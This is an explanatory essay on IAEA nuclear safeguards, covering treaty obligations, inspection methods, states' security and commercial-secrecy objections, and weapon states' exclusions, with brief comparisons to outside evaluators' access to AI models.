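# Security and confidentiality objections to IAEA inspections, and the same objections to outside access to AI models

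## What does the IAEA inspect, and who objects to what?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. States founded it in 1957 to help spread the civil uses of nuclear technology and to make sure that nobody used that help to make weapons. Its checks are called safeguards. Kristine Madden, one of the agency's evaluators, describes them in *Viewpoint* (2026) as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go into nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency in 2025 carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples.

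Nearly all IAEA inspection work takes place on other people's premises. A government may have a military laboratory next to the inspected site. A company may have spent decades developing the machine an inspector wants to see, and the plant's head of security may not want anyone to map the vault. States and operators have therefore long limited visits, cameras and access to documents, sometimes within the rules and sometimes in breach of them.

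### The treaty and the agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members meet this definition: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In exchange, it keeps the right to civil nuclear technology and is promised help in getting it, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. According to a safeguards booklet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), 190 countries have joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

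Safeguards cannot physically stop a state from taking its own uranium. Inspectors can only detect this early and report it to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency, and the Board can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The IAEA therefore offers "credible assurances" and says in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that these are not absolute. It relies on the risk of early detection to deter states.

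The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement, the IAEA looks for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. For two decades it concentrated on declared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement in force the whole time.

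The agency responded with a package of stronger measures. According to the NNSA, several governments objected that some of these went beyond what they had agreed to, and the agency had to split the package. It introduced measures such as environmental sampling on its own authority. It needed new consent from states for the rest, which included wider access, and in 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol as a model for giving that consent. A state that brings a protocol into force tells the agency more about its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit places that aren't open to routine inspection, which the agency calls complementary access. Protocols are voluntary. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol in force.

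The five nuclear-weapon states owe no safeguards under the treaty. All five have nonetheless signed voluntary-offer agreements, under which the state lists some or all of its civil facilities and the agency picks which to inspect. Part of the reason was commercial. Countries without weapons complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against competitors who had no inspectors in the building, and the IAEA gives the wish to calm that worry as one motive for the offers. The agency's aim under such an agreement is correspondingly narrow: to detect any withdrawal of material from the selected facilities that the agreement does not permit. (India, Israel and Pakistan have an older type of agreement, which covers only specified items.)

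### How much material matters

IAEA inspectors measure the losses they look for against a "significant quantity", which the agency defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more. Below 20%, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further and would lose some in the process.

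In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) objects to the common reading of these figures as the least that a bomb requires. He points out that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, works with 4 kg of plutonium. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted 4 kg. It has no money for that, so its choice of figure is partly a budget decision.

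How fast a state could use the material in a bomb matters too. The IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components takes seven to ten days, compared with three to twelve months for uranium enriched below 20%. Keeping inspectors out for a month is therefore far riskier at a store of highly enriched metal than at an ordinary fuel plant.

Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, cites the IAEA's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the US and Israeli attacks. If all of it was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

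### One inspection of an enrichment plant

Most of the difficulty with inspections arises at enrichment plants, because the same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material. The operator spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only a little, so the operator pipes many of them together into a cascade. Natural uranium arrives in steel cylinders, enriched product leaves in others, and the depleted remainder goes to a storage yard. A Dutch plant shown in an IAEA film raises the uranium-235 content from 0.71% to at most 6%, whereas weapons-grade uranium is above 85%. An operator who wanted to cheat could remove declared product, feed in unrecorded uranium, or rearrange the cascades to enrich further than declared.

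The inspection starts with paper. The operator keeps accounts for each defined area of the plant, and the state sends reports drawn from them to Vienna. The sum at the centre is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between the amount of uranium recorded and the amount measured is never exactly zero, because scales have errors and some uranium sticks to the inside of the pipes. The inspector has to judge whether the gap is bigger than such causes can explain.

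Next she goes to the yard to check that the cylinders exist. She counts them, checks their numbers against the ledger, weighs a selection, and holds a radiation detector against the steel to estimate the enrichment of the uranium inside. She takes a small sample for the agency's laboratory to get an exact figure. A standard product cylinder filled with uranium enriched to 5% holds roughly 75 kg of uranium-235, about one significant quantity, so even one missing cylinder would be serious.

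Between visits, inspectors rely on equipment to monitor a facility. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* lists cameras, seals that show whether cylinders have been tampered with, and online monitors that track the enrichment level while the plant runs. None of these works everywhere. Seals work well on cylinders that sit untouched for a year, but badly on those that workers connect and disconnect every week. Motion-triggered cameras are ideal in a silent vault, but in a busy hall they take thousands of pictures of people doing their jobs.

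One remedy is to collect more data from the plant itself. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method at France's Georges Besse II enrichment plant, where the IAEA works alongside Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. An operator may find this less intrusive than more frequent visits, but a continuous record of how a plant runs would also be useful to a competitor.

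The inspector also wipes surfaces with a cloth. Wagman explains in *Life cycle of a sample* that the agency uses these swipe samples to verify that a state's declaration is correct and complete. Dust from the process settles on walls and equipment, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle of it. If a plant has declared no uranium enriched above 5% and a particle is enriched to 40%, the discrepancy has to be explained. Swipes also work outside declared plants. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in June 2025 that the agency had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran, which inspectors had visited in 2019 and 2020, and had sought explanations ever since. Such a sensitive method makes some hosts nervous because they cannot know beforehand everything a cloth will pick up.

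Inspectors use all these tools to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been. If last year's seal is intact and the camera ran without a gap, they don't need to measure the container's contents again. If the record breaks, they have to measure afresh, which is slow for material that is still there and may be impossible for anything that has moved. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* notes that Iran has not let the agency monitor its centrifuge production since early 2021. Inspectors can count the machines in the declared halls, but that count cannot show whether others went elsewhere. Kelly reports that when Grossi spoke in June 2026 of returning to Iran, the first goal he named was to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

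### Three grounds of objection

Governments object on grounds of national security. A nuclear-weapon state fears that inspectors from any other country, even a friendly one, will learn something about its warheads or military stocks, since the treaty forbids it to help anyone else towards a bomb. A state without nuclear weapons should have no warheads to hide, but it may have missile factories, air defences or military laboratories near the site that inspectors want to see. It worries that information sent to the IAEA in Vienna might reach an enemy's intelligence service or the air force planners who choose its targets, since inspectors are citizens of member states, some of them hostile to the host.

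Iran has pressed this objection hardest. The IAEA (2026) reports that in February 2026 Iran replied to a demand for access by saying that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made the normal implementation of safeguards legally untenable. The agency had already offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, as long as the arrangements stayed within the safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2026).

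The companies that build and run the plants worry about commercial secrecy, though they usually have to raise it through their government, which is the party to the agreement. They fear that competitors will learn their secrets, because an inspector may come from a country with a rival firm or later go to work for one. In a centrifuge business, the valuable secrets include the material, shape and speed of the spinning rotor and the way the machines connect. Centrifuge designs are both trade secrets and weapons secrets. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the Dutch enrichment programme. According to the NNSA, the network he later ran sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His case shows what a leak of such designs can do, but it is not evidence that inspections cause leaks, because he was an employee and not an inspector.

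Physical protection means the measures that guard nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The objectors here are plant security managers and the national regulators above them, who fear thieves, terrorists and disgruntled insiders. They want as few people as possible to know where the vault is, how many guards there are, how the alarms are laid out and when material is transported. They worry that a floor plan in an inspector's files is one more copy that someone could steal, though hardly anyone thinks the inspector would steal the plutonium herself. This is a good reason to search and escort visitors and to keep drawings locked up on site, but a weak reason to turn inspectors away, since the plant lets its own cleaners and contractors in every day.

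The law recognises such concerns. In the preamble to the United Kingdom's additional protocol (UK government, 2024), the parties recall that the agency must respect physical protection and other security provisions and take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. A single drawing of a cascade hall could fall under all of these headings, so a host who wants to withhold it can cite whichever seems most persuasive.

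The ground of an objection is also a poor guide to how severe the resulting restriction will be. The harshest restriction is to refuse entry. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals from a pond holding some 8,000 spent fuel rods, interfered with the agency's surveillance equipment and expelled the last two inspectors. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* reports that the agency could then no longer verify that the material remained in peaceful use. Iran has allowed limited access. The IAEA's Director General (2026) told the Board in June 2026 that inspectors had recently visited the Bushehr power reactor but had visited no other declared nuclear facility in the country during the reporting period.

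A host can instead let inspectors in but limit what they see, by covering a machine, fixing the route or switching off a screen. Whether this weakens the inspection depends on what the inspector needs to check. She can verify the weight of a cylinder, for example, without seeing a rotor. Managed access, in which the two sides arrange a visit to protect specified secrets, relies on inspectors being able to make their checks without seeing those secrets.

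The host may also show everything but restrict what leaves the site. Inspectors can then read a sensitive drawing in the plant manager's office but not take it to Vienna, or the state may forbid cameras to transmit their data abroad. The IAEA considers whether a state permits remote transmission when it plans its work there. These limits require more time and travel but usually don't affect the finding. Swipe samples are an exception, because the dust they collect has to be analyzed in a laboratory elsewhere.

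An inspector can't tell from any of this whether a given objection is honest. The IAEA lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material, but obstacles that exist for a good reason look much the same to inspectors.

People who write about outside checks on artificial intelligence cite this history because AI developers now raise similar objections. A developer's most valuable possession is its file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, given enough computing power. Outside evaluators testing whether a model is dangerous often ask for closer access than the developer will give. Developers answer that a foreign state might obtain the technology, that a rival might learn how they trained the model, or that each additional person with access increases the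 risk of theft. Nuclear inspectors have worked around such fears for more than half a century, under binding agreements and with an agreed figure for how much missing material matters, but AI evaluators have no settled equivalent of that figure.

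## What may a state withhold under an ordinary safeguards agreement?

Comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a model, INFCIRC/153, that the IAEA's Board approved in 1971. The model lists what an agreement "should provide", and each state's agreement turns the list into binding articles, usually with the same numbers. Iran's agreement, in force since May 1974, is published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), and its Articles 4, 5, 8, 9 and 14 match the model's paragraphs almost word for word. The IAEA's handbook for governments, *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), explains these clauses but has no legal status, so a state that wants to withhold something has to find its grounds in the agreement.

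### Interference, secrecy and the choice of inspectors

Paragraph 4 requires the agency to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development, avoid "undue interference" in its peaceful nuclear activities, and respect prudent management of its plants. An operator can invoke this against an inspector who wants to stop a production line at a bad moment. Other clauses bar inspectors from operating equipment themselves or giving orders to staff, and allow the state to send escorts with them as long as the escorts don't slow them down. These provisions limit how the agency carries out an inspection, but they don't give a state grounds to refuse one, and the word "undue" implies that some interference is allowed.

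Under paragraph 5, the agency must do all it can to keep trade secrets and other confidential material safe, and it may not pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person. As an exception, the agency may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the work requires. The clause is written on the expectation that the agency will receive secrets, so a government can't refuse a question just because the answer is confidential. It can reasonably worry about the exception, though, because some governments on the Board may be unfriendly.

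The state has more power over which inspectors come. The Director General proposes each inspector in writing, giving their name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object later to someone it has accepted. In both cases it need not give a reason, and the agency has to propose someone else. A government that fears spies can therefore turn down every inspector from a hostile country without accusing anyone. This power is limited by paragraph 9, under which the Director General refers repeated refusals to the Board for "appropriate action" if they would impede inspections. Paragraph 9 gives no number for "repeated", which left room for a state to remove experienced inspectors a few at a time, as Iran later did.

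### A drawing that never goes to Vienna

Paragraph 8 allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs for its job. If a government regards a design as "of particular sensitivity", such as a detailed drawing of a centrifuge hall, it may keep the drawing at home, and the agency can't overrule that judgment. The government must still let inspectors examine the drawing on the state's premises and keep it readily available for them to examine again. The two sides have to agree on whether inspectors may take notes.

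The government must still send Vienna a good deal about the plant:

- its purpose, location and nominal capacity;
- its general layout, including, as far as feasible, the form, location and flow of nuclear material and the position of the important equipment that handles it;
- the features that matter for accounting, seals and cameras;
- the operator's procedures for measuring flows and taking stock.

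An operator can supply all of this information without revealing the shape of a rotor. For a new plant, the information is due as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. If the operator later plans a change that affects safeguards, the state must report it early enough for the agency to adjust its methods.

The model agreement doesn't limit how many times inspectors may look at the drawing. The agency re-examines design information when operating conditions change, when safeguards technology improves, or when experience gives it a reason, so a government that showed the drawing once and then permanently withheld it would be in breach. The agency may also send inspectors to compare the plant with the drawing, on at least a week's notice. These visits don't count towards the yearly limits on routine inspections.

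The agency keeps its accounts by "material balance area", a zone in which it can measure everything that enters and leaves. A state may also request a special area around a process step to protect commercially sensitive information. Inspectors then check the uranium going in and coming out, but do not examine the machinery inside. This works as long as they can account for everything that crosses the boundary.

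### Where inspectors may go, and how often

Routine inspectors may see a plant's accounting and operating records, but they may go only to the "strategic points" listed in the subsidiary arrangements, a detailed annex that the state and the agency negotiate. The agency picks these points when it examines the plant's design, and together they must yield all the information that safeguards there normally require. At an enrichment plant, they might include the scales where workers weigh cylinders and the place where they take samples. A routine inspector has no right to enter a nearby workshop that isn't a listed point, and the state need not give a reason for keeping her out. This rule covers most of what a state lawfully keeps from inspectors, without any need for a secrecy clause.

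The model also caps the number of inspection days. A reactor or sealed store gets at most one-sixth of a man-year of routine inspection annually, which is 50 days of one inspector's time. For most plants handling uranium enriched to 5% or less, the ceiling is

maximum inspector-days per year = 100 + 0.4 × E

Here E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A fuel factory that ships 100 tonnes of 5% uranium a year, and never holds more than that, has an E of 100,000 × 0.05², or 250, and a ceiling of 200 inspector-days. Plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5% have a ceiling of 30 × √E days, or 450 days if that is higher. Even within these limits, the agency may inspect only as much as effective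 safeguards require.

The IAEA usually gives a week's notice of an inspection, or 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with more sensitive material. It may make some routine inspections without notice.

The agency can seek access beyond the strategic points through a special inspection. It may ask for one to check a state's report of an unusual event, such as a possible loss of material, or when it considers that the state's information and explanations, together with the results of routine inspections, are not enough for it to do its job. It can then seek additional information or access to additional places, and the model agreement contains no exemption for military buildings. But the two sides must first consult, and the agency obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can take the question to the Board, and either side can ask for arbitration.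 A determined government can use these steps to gain time, but it doesn't make the final decision. North Korea refused outright when the agency requested a special inspection in 1993.

### Uranium for submarines

Only paragraph 14 lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid military reactors, so a state without nuclear weapons may build a nuclear-powered submarine. It must tell the agency about the activity, confirm that it hasn't promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and agree not to make explosives from it while safeguards are off. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, when or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards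 resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The arrangement needs the agency's agreement, but only on matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. The agency doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it, which makes verification harder. Grossi told reporters in June 2026 that inspectors need technical ways to check that the same amount of uranium returns to harbour as left it, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* (2026). The amounts will never match exactly, because a reactor consumes uranium-235 as it runs. How much it consumes depends on how hard and how long the crew drove the submarine, which a navy will want to keep secret.

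It is also unclear when the exemption starts and ends. Safeguards lapse "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity", which clearly covers a reactor at sea, but much less clearly covers making the fuel, storing it at a naval yard or keeping it after use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) treats the point of withdrawal as a separate topic. Inspectors can no longer track material in an easily diverted form if it leaves safeguards as loose powder at a fuel factory, and the gap in their oversight is far smaller if it leaves as a finished core that they have counted and sealed.

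No state has yet concluded such an arrangement, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report* noted in November 2026. Australia is negotiating one for the eight submarines it plans under AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, June 2026) described the talks as ongoing, with a further round in Australia that March. The talks cover the material balance area and the approach to the new facilities and site. Inspectors have meanwhile made complementary access visits and taken environmental samples at places connected with the programme.

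The three partners say that the agency will still be able to confirm that Australia has diverted no declared material, misused no declared facility and hidden no nuclear activity. That is more than paragraph 14 demands, and outsiders can't test the claim while the talks are confidential. But Australia has a strong reason to offer more than the minimum. The Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna said in 2025 that, under the partners' agreement, Australia can receive no nuclear material or equipment from the other two until the arrangement is in place.

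China has repeatedly put the AUKUS project on the Board's agenda. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) rejects the suggestion that the partners mean to bypass the Board, and says the finished arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action". It doesn't say whether that means a vote. Paragraph 14 doesn't settle the question either, because it requires agreement with "the Agency" without specifying which part of it.

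Brazil's talks fall under a different text, Article 13 of the agreement between Brazil, Argentina, their shared inspectorate and the IAEA. According to the IAEA (2024), the article specifically covers nuclear propulsion, including submarines and prototypes, and provides for "special procedures". Brazil opened the talks with a letter of 10 December 2021, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023), and they were still going on in November 2026. Because Brazil enriches uranium itself, it has no foreign fuel supplier to satisfy first, so its arrangement may be the better test of what the agency can obtain by its own efforts.

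Critics worry about precedent, and InDepthNews argued that the Australian and Brazilian projects could encourage South Korea and Japan to follow. In September, The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that South Korea had since formally asked for its own talks with the agency. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States would not provide nuclear material if the talks went badly. A state planning a military reactor still has its ordinary safeguards duties. Rauf (2026) points out that South Korea must report its plans to the agency under its safeguards agreement and additional protocol.

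### No general security exception

INFCIRC/153, the model for ordinary safeguards agreements, has no clause that lets a state withhold information it considers vital to its security. The word "security" occurs in it only once, in the phrase "financial security", in a paragraph about insurance against nuclear damage. Some other treaties, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, do let a party withhold information if it judges that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

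The nearest equivalent is paragraph 76(d). If a state concludes that "unusual circumstances" require extended limits on access, it and the agency must promptly make arrangements that enable the agency to do its job despite those limits. The Director General reports each arrangement to the Board. The state may judge for itself whether circumstances are unusual, but it can't use the clause to suspend inspections indefinitely, because it must still help find another way for inspectors to work.

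If a state withholds too much, the Board has two powers. Under paragraph 18, it can decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification and call for it without delay, even during a dispute. Under paragraph 19, it can find that the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion, and report the state to the Security Council. It must first consider how much assurance the existing measures provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. It does not need proof that any material is missing, so a state can be reported solely because it withheld what the agency needed for verification. The state cannot take the paragraph 19 finding to arbitration.

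A government also cannot lawfully cancel the agreement and stay in the treaty, because paragraph 26 keeps the agreement in force for as long as the state is a party. To end it, the state would have to leave the treaty, which Article X allows on three months' notice if the state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

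## Why may nuclear-weapon states keep inspectors out of some sites?

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have a general security exception, which ordinary safeguards agreements don't include. The United States, for example, may keep inspectors away from anything it judges to have direct significance for its national security, without needing anyone else's agreement.

The five nuclear-weapon states can keep inspectors out of some sites because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them different obligations from other members. Safeguards check the promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, which the five did not make. They promised not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. An inspector who counts fuel rods at a power station learns almost nothing about whether they are keeping either promise.

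### The offers of 1967

Some of the treaty's most important members nearly stayed out because it required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, describes the dispute. In 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community complained that their competitors in the weapon states would not be inspected. They also feared for their industrial secrets. Negotiators tried to write safeguards for the weapon states into the treaty but failed.

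On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. Nobody expected the offers to stop either country from making bombs. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation credits them with bringing the main industrial countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and notes that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance.

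They also created a cost problem. Nearly 50 governments met in Vienna from 1970 to work out the new safeguards agreements, and they realised that the two countries had as many eligible facilities as all the states without weapons combined. Inspecting everything would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, and the agency would have spent the extra money monitoring material that its owners could lawfully put into warheads. As a compromise, Australia proposed that the agency fully inspect only plants of advanced design or those in sensitive areas of international competition.

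### How the American agreement works

The United States signed its agreement in 1977, and it came into force in December 1980. The IAEA published it as INFCIRC/288.

The US government draws up a list of facilities eligible for IAEA inspection, leaving out any associated with activities of direct national-security significance. The agreement doesn't define that phrase, and the government alone decides what goes on the list. The first list had more than 200 entries, including commercial plants and some Department of Energy facilities.

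The IAEA then chooses plants from the list, and the United States cannot veto its choices. The agency only has to take account of the government's duty to treat similar American companies alike. At a chosen plant, it follows the same procedures as at a similar plant in a state without nuclear weapons. The operator hands over design information, keeps accounts and receives routine inspections. The agency can also put other listed plants in a lighter category, whose operators must still provide design information and accounts but are not routinely inspected. Australia and several other governments had wanted every eligible plant to have at least some of these obligations. The IAEA feared that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff, so the agreement lets the agency decide how many plants to include.

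In early 1981 the IAEA picked two power reactors and a fuel factory to inspect. It replaced them about every two years until 1988, which spread the burden among companies. In August 1983 it also picked a new centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, where inspectors could enter the cascade halls unannounced a limited number of times.

One of the two ways the United States can take back what it has offered is to move material from a selected plant to a place that isn't on the list, as long as it notifies the agency beforehand. If a plant holds 500 kg of enriched uranium and the government gives notice that it is moving 100 kg to a military site, safeguards on the 100 kg end when it leaves. The accounts are then in order if the inspector finds the remaining 400 kg. In a state without nuclear weapons, the same shipment would be a violation unless it fell under the narrow exemption for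 uses such as submarine reactors.

The government can also remove a whole facility from the list. If the plant has been selected, the government must tell the agency the removal date and the quantity and composition of the material inside. It must normally do this in advance, except "in exceptional circumstances". The State Department says the right to remove facilities exists because a civil plant might take on military work. The wording is broader and lets the United States change the list "as it deems appropriate". The Portsmouth plant left the list because the Department of Energy cancelled the project in 1985 and took the uranium away.

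The IAEA's Board can still find the United States in breach, for instance if nuclear material disappears from a plant selected for inspection without notice. It can demand a remedy and eventually report the matter to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If either side considers a change to the agreement necessary and the two cannot agree on it, either may end the agreement on six months' notice. A state without nuclear weapons is bound by its inspection agreement for as long as it stays in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

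### The wider exclusion in the Additional Protocol

The 1977 exclusion applies to facilities, which was enough while inspectors visited only listed facilities. The Additional Protocol covers much more, including component factories, research that uses no nuclear material, and other buildings on a nuclear site. The United States signed its own version in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the IAEA Safeguards Regime* (2008), the US version differs from the model protocol only in containing a national-security exclusion and in allowing managed access to protect national-security information as well as the secrets that any state may protect.

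Under Article 1.b of the US protocol, the government need not apply the protocol where inspectors would see activities that bear directly on national security, or any "locations or information associated with such activities". The quoted phrase allows the government to exclude an office or a document as well as a plant. When Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, sent the protocol to the president, he explained that the government can leave a place out of its declaration, refuse a visit that the agency requests, or allow the visit but forbid a particular technique (Powell 2002, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*). His example was environmental sampling, which the United States will not let inspectors do at any current or former site of its weapons production complex.

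The United States also declares only unclassified activities to which it can give inspectors enough access to verify them. Its declaration should therefore be accurate, but it is deliberately incomplete. In a state without nuclear weapons, by contrast, the IAEA uses the protocol mainly to check whether the declaration is complete.

Only the department or agency whose secrets are at stake, acting under the president's authority, can decide to use the exclusion. The Department of Energy, for example, would decide for its own weapons laboratories. In April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador in Vienna, wrote to the IAEA's Director General to explain how the United States understood the clause. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, summarises the letter as saying that invoking the exclusion is a "unilateral prerogative" that nobody may challenge or review, and that the United States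 intends to make "full and repeated use" of it. Congress later adopted the letter's principles in the law that implements the protocol. The findings in *22 USC 8101* (U.S. Congress) rule out any inspection or declaration of direct national-security significance.

Article 1.b doesn't specify who decides whether the exclusion applies. It depends on what access "would result" in, which reads like a factual test, and the claim that the United States has sole discretion comes from the American explanations. In theory the IAEA could argue that a particular refusal fails the test and use the 1977 agreement's provisions for consultation and arbitration, but it would have little chance of success. Powell wrote that the agency "knows and accepts" that the United States will have undeclared material and activities, some of them at places in its civil programme. An arbitrator would also struggle to decide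 whether a building holds a military secret without learning the secret.

### What the other four offer

The other weapon states made their agreements separately. The Soviet agreement came into force 15 years after the treaty did, and France and China had theirs in place before they joined the treaty in 1992. These offers therefore can't have helped to win support for the treaty in the 1960s, although the Bureau of Industry and Security credits all five states with doing so.

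The facility figures below are for 2022 and come from the IAEA's annual report, as listed by the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. They include facilities that merely contained safeguarded material, so inspectors may not have visited all of them regularly. The IAEA doesn't publish how many inspections it carries out in these countries.

| State | Agreement in force | What the state offers | What it can withdraw | Facilities in 2022 |
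|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | Facilities without direct national-security significance | Material or whole facilities | 1 (a store) |
| United Kingdom | 1978, replaced at the end of 2020 | Civil material and facilities, with a national-security exclusion | Material, for national-security reasons | 3 (an enrichment plant and two stores) |
| France | 1981 | Civil material that France designates | Designated material | 3 (a fuel factory, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant) |
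| Russia | 1985 | Civil facilities that Russia lists | Material or listed facilities | 1 (a store) |
| China | 1989 | Civil facilities that China lists | Material or listed facilities | 2 (a power reactor and an enrichment plant) |

Britain replaced its safeguards agreement with the IAEA because it left the European Union. The old agreement also included Euratom, whose inspectors checked civil plants throughout Britain whether or not the IAEA had selected them. The new one is between Britain and the IAEA alone. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes how this British regulator now oversees operators under regulations from 2019 and helps the IAEA do its work. A national regulator therefore oversees British civil plants that the IAEA doesn't select, while Euratom still inspects similar plants in France.

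### Does the case for the exclusion hold?

Defenders of the exclusion argue that a weapon state may legally possess nuclear weapons, so it breaks no promise when it moves its own uranium from a civil plant to a military one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) concludes that there is little for the IAEA to discover in the United States. This is right for most American material. Iran and Japan can't claim the same exclusion, because a warhead workshop in either country would be a serious violation. A government that wanted to exempt its military AI from outside checks would likewise need to show that the checks weren't meant to cover military uses.

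The legal argument is weaker for material that a weapon state has promised to keep out of weapons. In 1993 President Clinton said that the United States would place material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards, to show that it was dismantling weapons irreversibly. Inspectors then began checking highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford. Diversion mattered at both sites, but the 1977 agreement allows the United States to withdraw material after giving notice. Inspectors can confirm that the plutonium is in storage today, but they have to rely on the government's promise to keep it there.

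The second reason for keeping inspectors out is that they could learn weapon secrets. The most convincing example is the ban on taking samples at weapons sites. Dust from a production hall can show which isotopes went into warheads. It stays on walls for years, so if the ban covered only working plants, inspectors could still get this information from closed ones.

But the secrecy argument doesn't justify an exclusion this broad. Much that matters to national security has nothing to do with warhead design, and letting an inspector see it wouldn't help anyone build a bomb. Even where a site contains a secret machine, covering the machine may be enough. The US protocol allows for this through managed access at places with national-security significance. Powell gave the example of an installation that does both ordinary civil work and secret military work, where inspectors might see only the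 civil work. The secrecy argument justifies complete exclusion only where no such arrangement would protect the secret.

The last argument for the exclusion is that the state must decide for itself what to exclude, because it can't prove that a building holds a secret without revealing something about it. This is a strong reason not to give the IAEA the decision, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the state is protecting a secret or avoiding an inconvenience. Linton Brooks, who then headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, assured Congress that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception". Hirsch argues that the United States mustn't read the exclusion so broadly that the duty to apply the protocol loses its meaning, but neither this argument nor Brooks's assurance gives the IAEA a way to check how the exclusion is used.

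The domestic rules also favour secrecy. Before the government adds a place to its declaration, the president must certify to Congress that this won't harm national security, and Congress then has 60 days to block the addition. If the government removes a place on security grounds, the president only has to report the removal. Hirsch correctly points out that only additions can endanger secrets, but an official who wants to avoid trouble will still find it easier to remove places than to add them.

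### Is it unfair to everyone else?

The charge of discrimination returned in the 1990s, when the United States was pressing for the Additional Protocol. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted US efforts to strengthen the draft and pointed out that the protocol wouldn't apply to the United States. According to Hirsch, the deadlock ended when President Clinton promised to apply the new measures in the United States as fully as its treaty obligations allowed.

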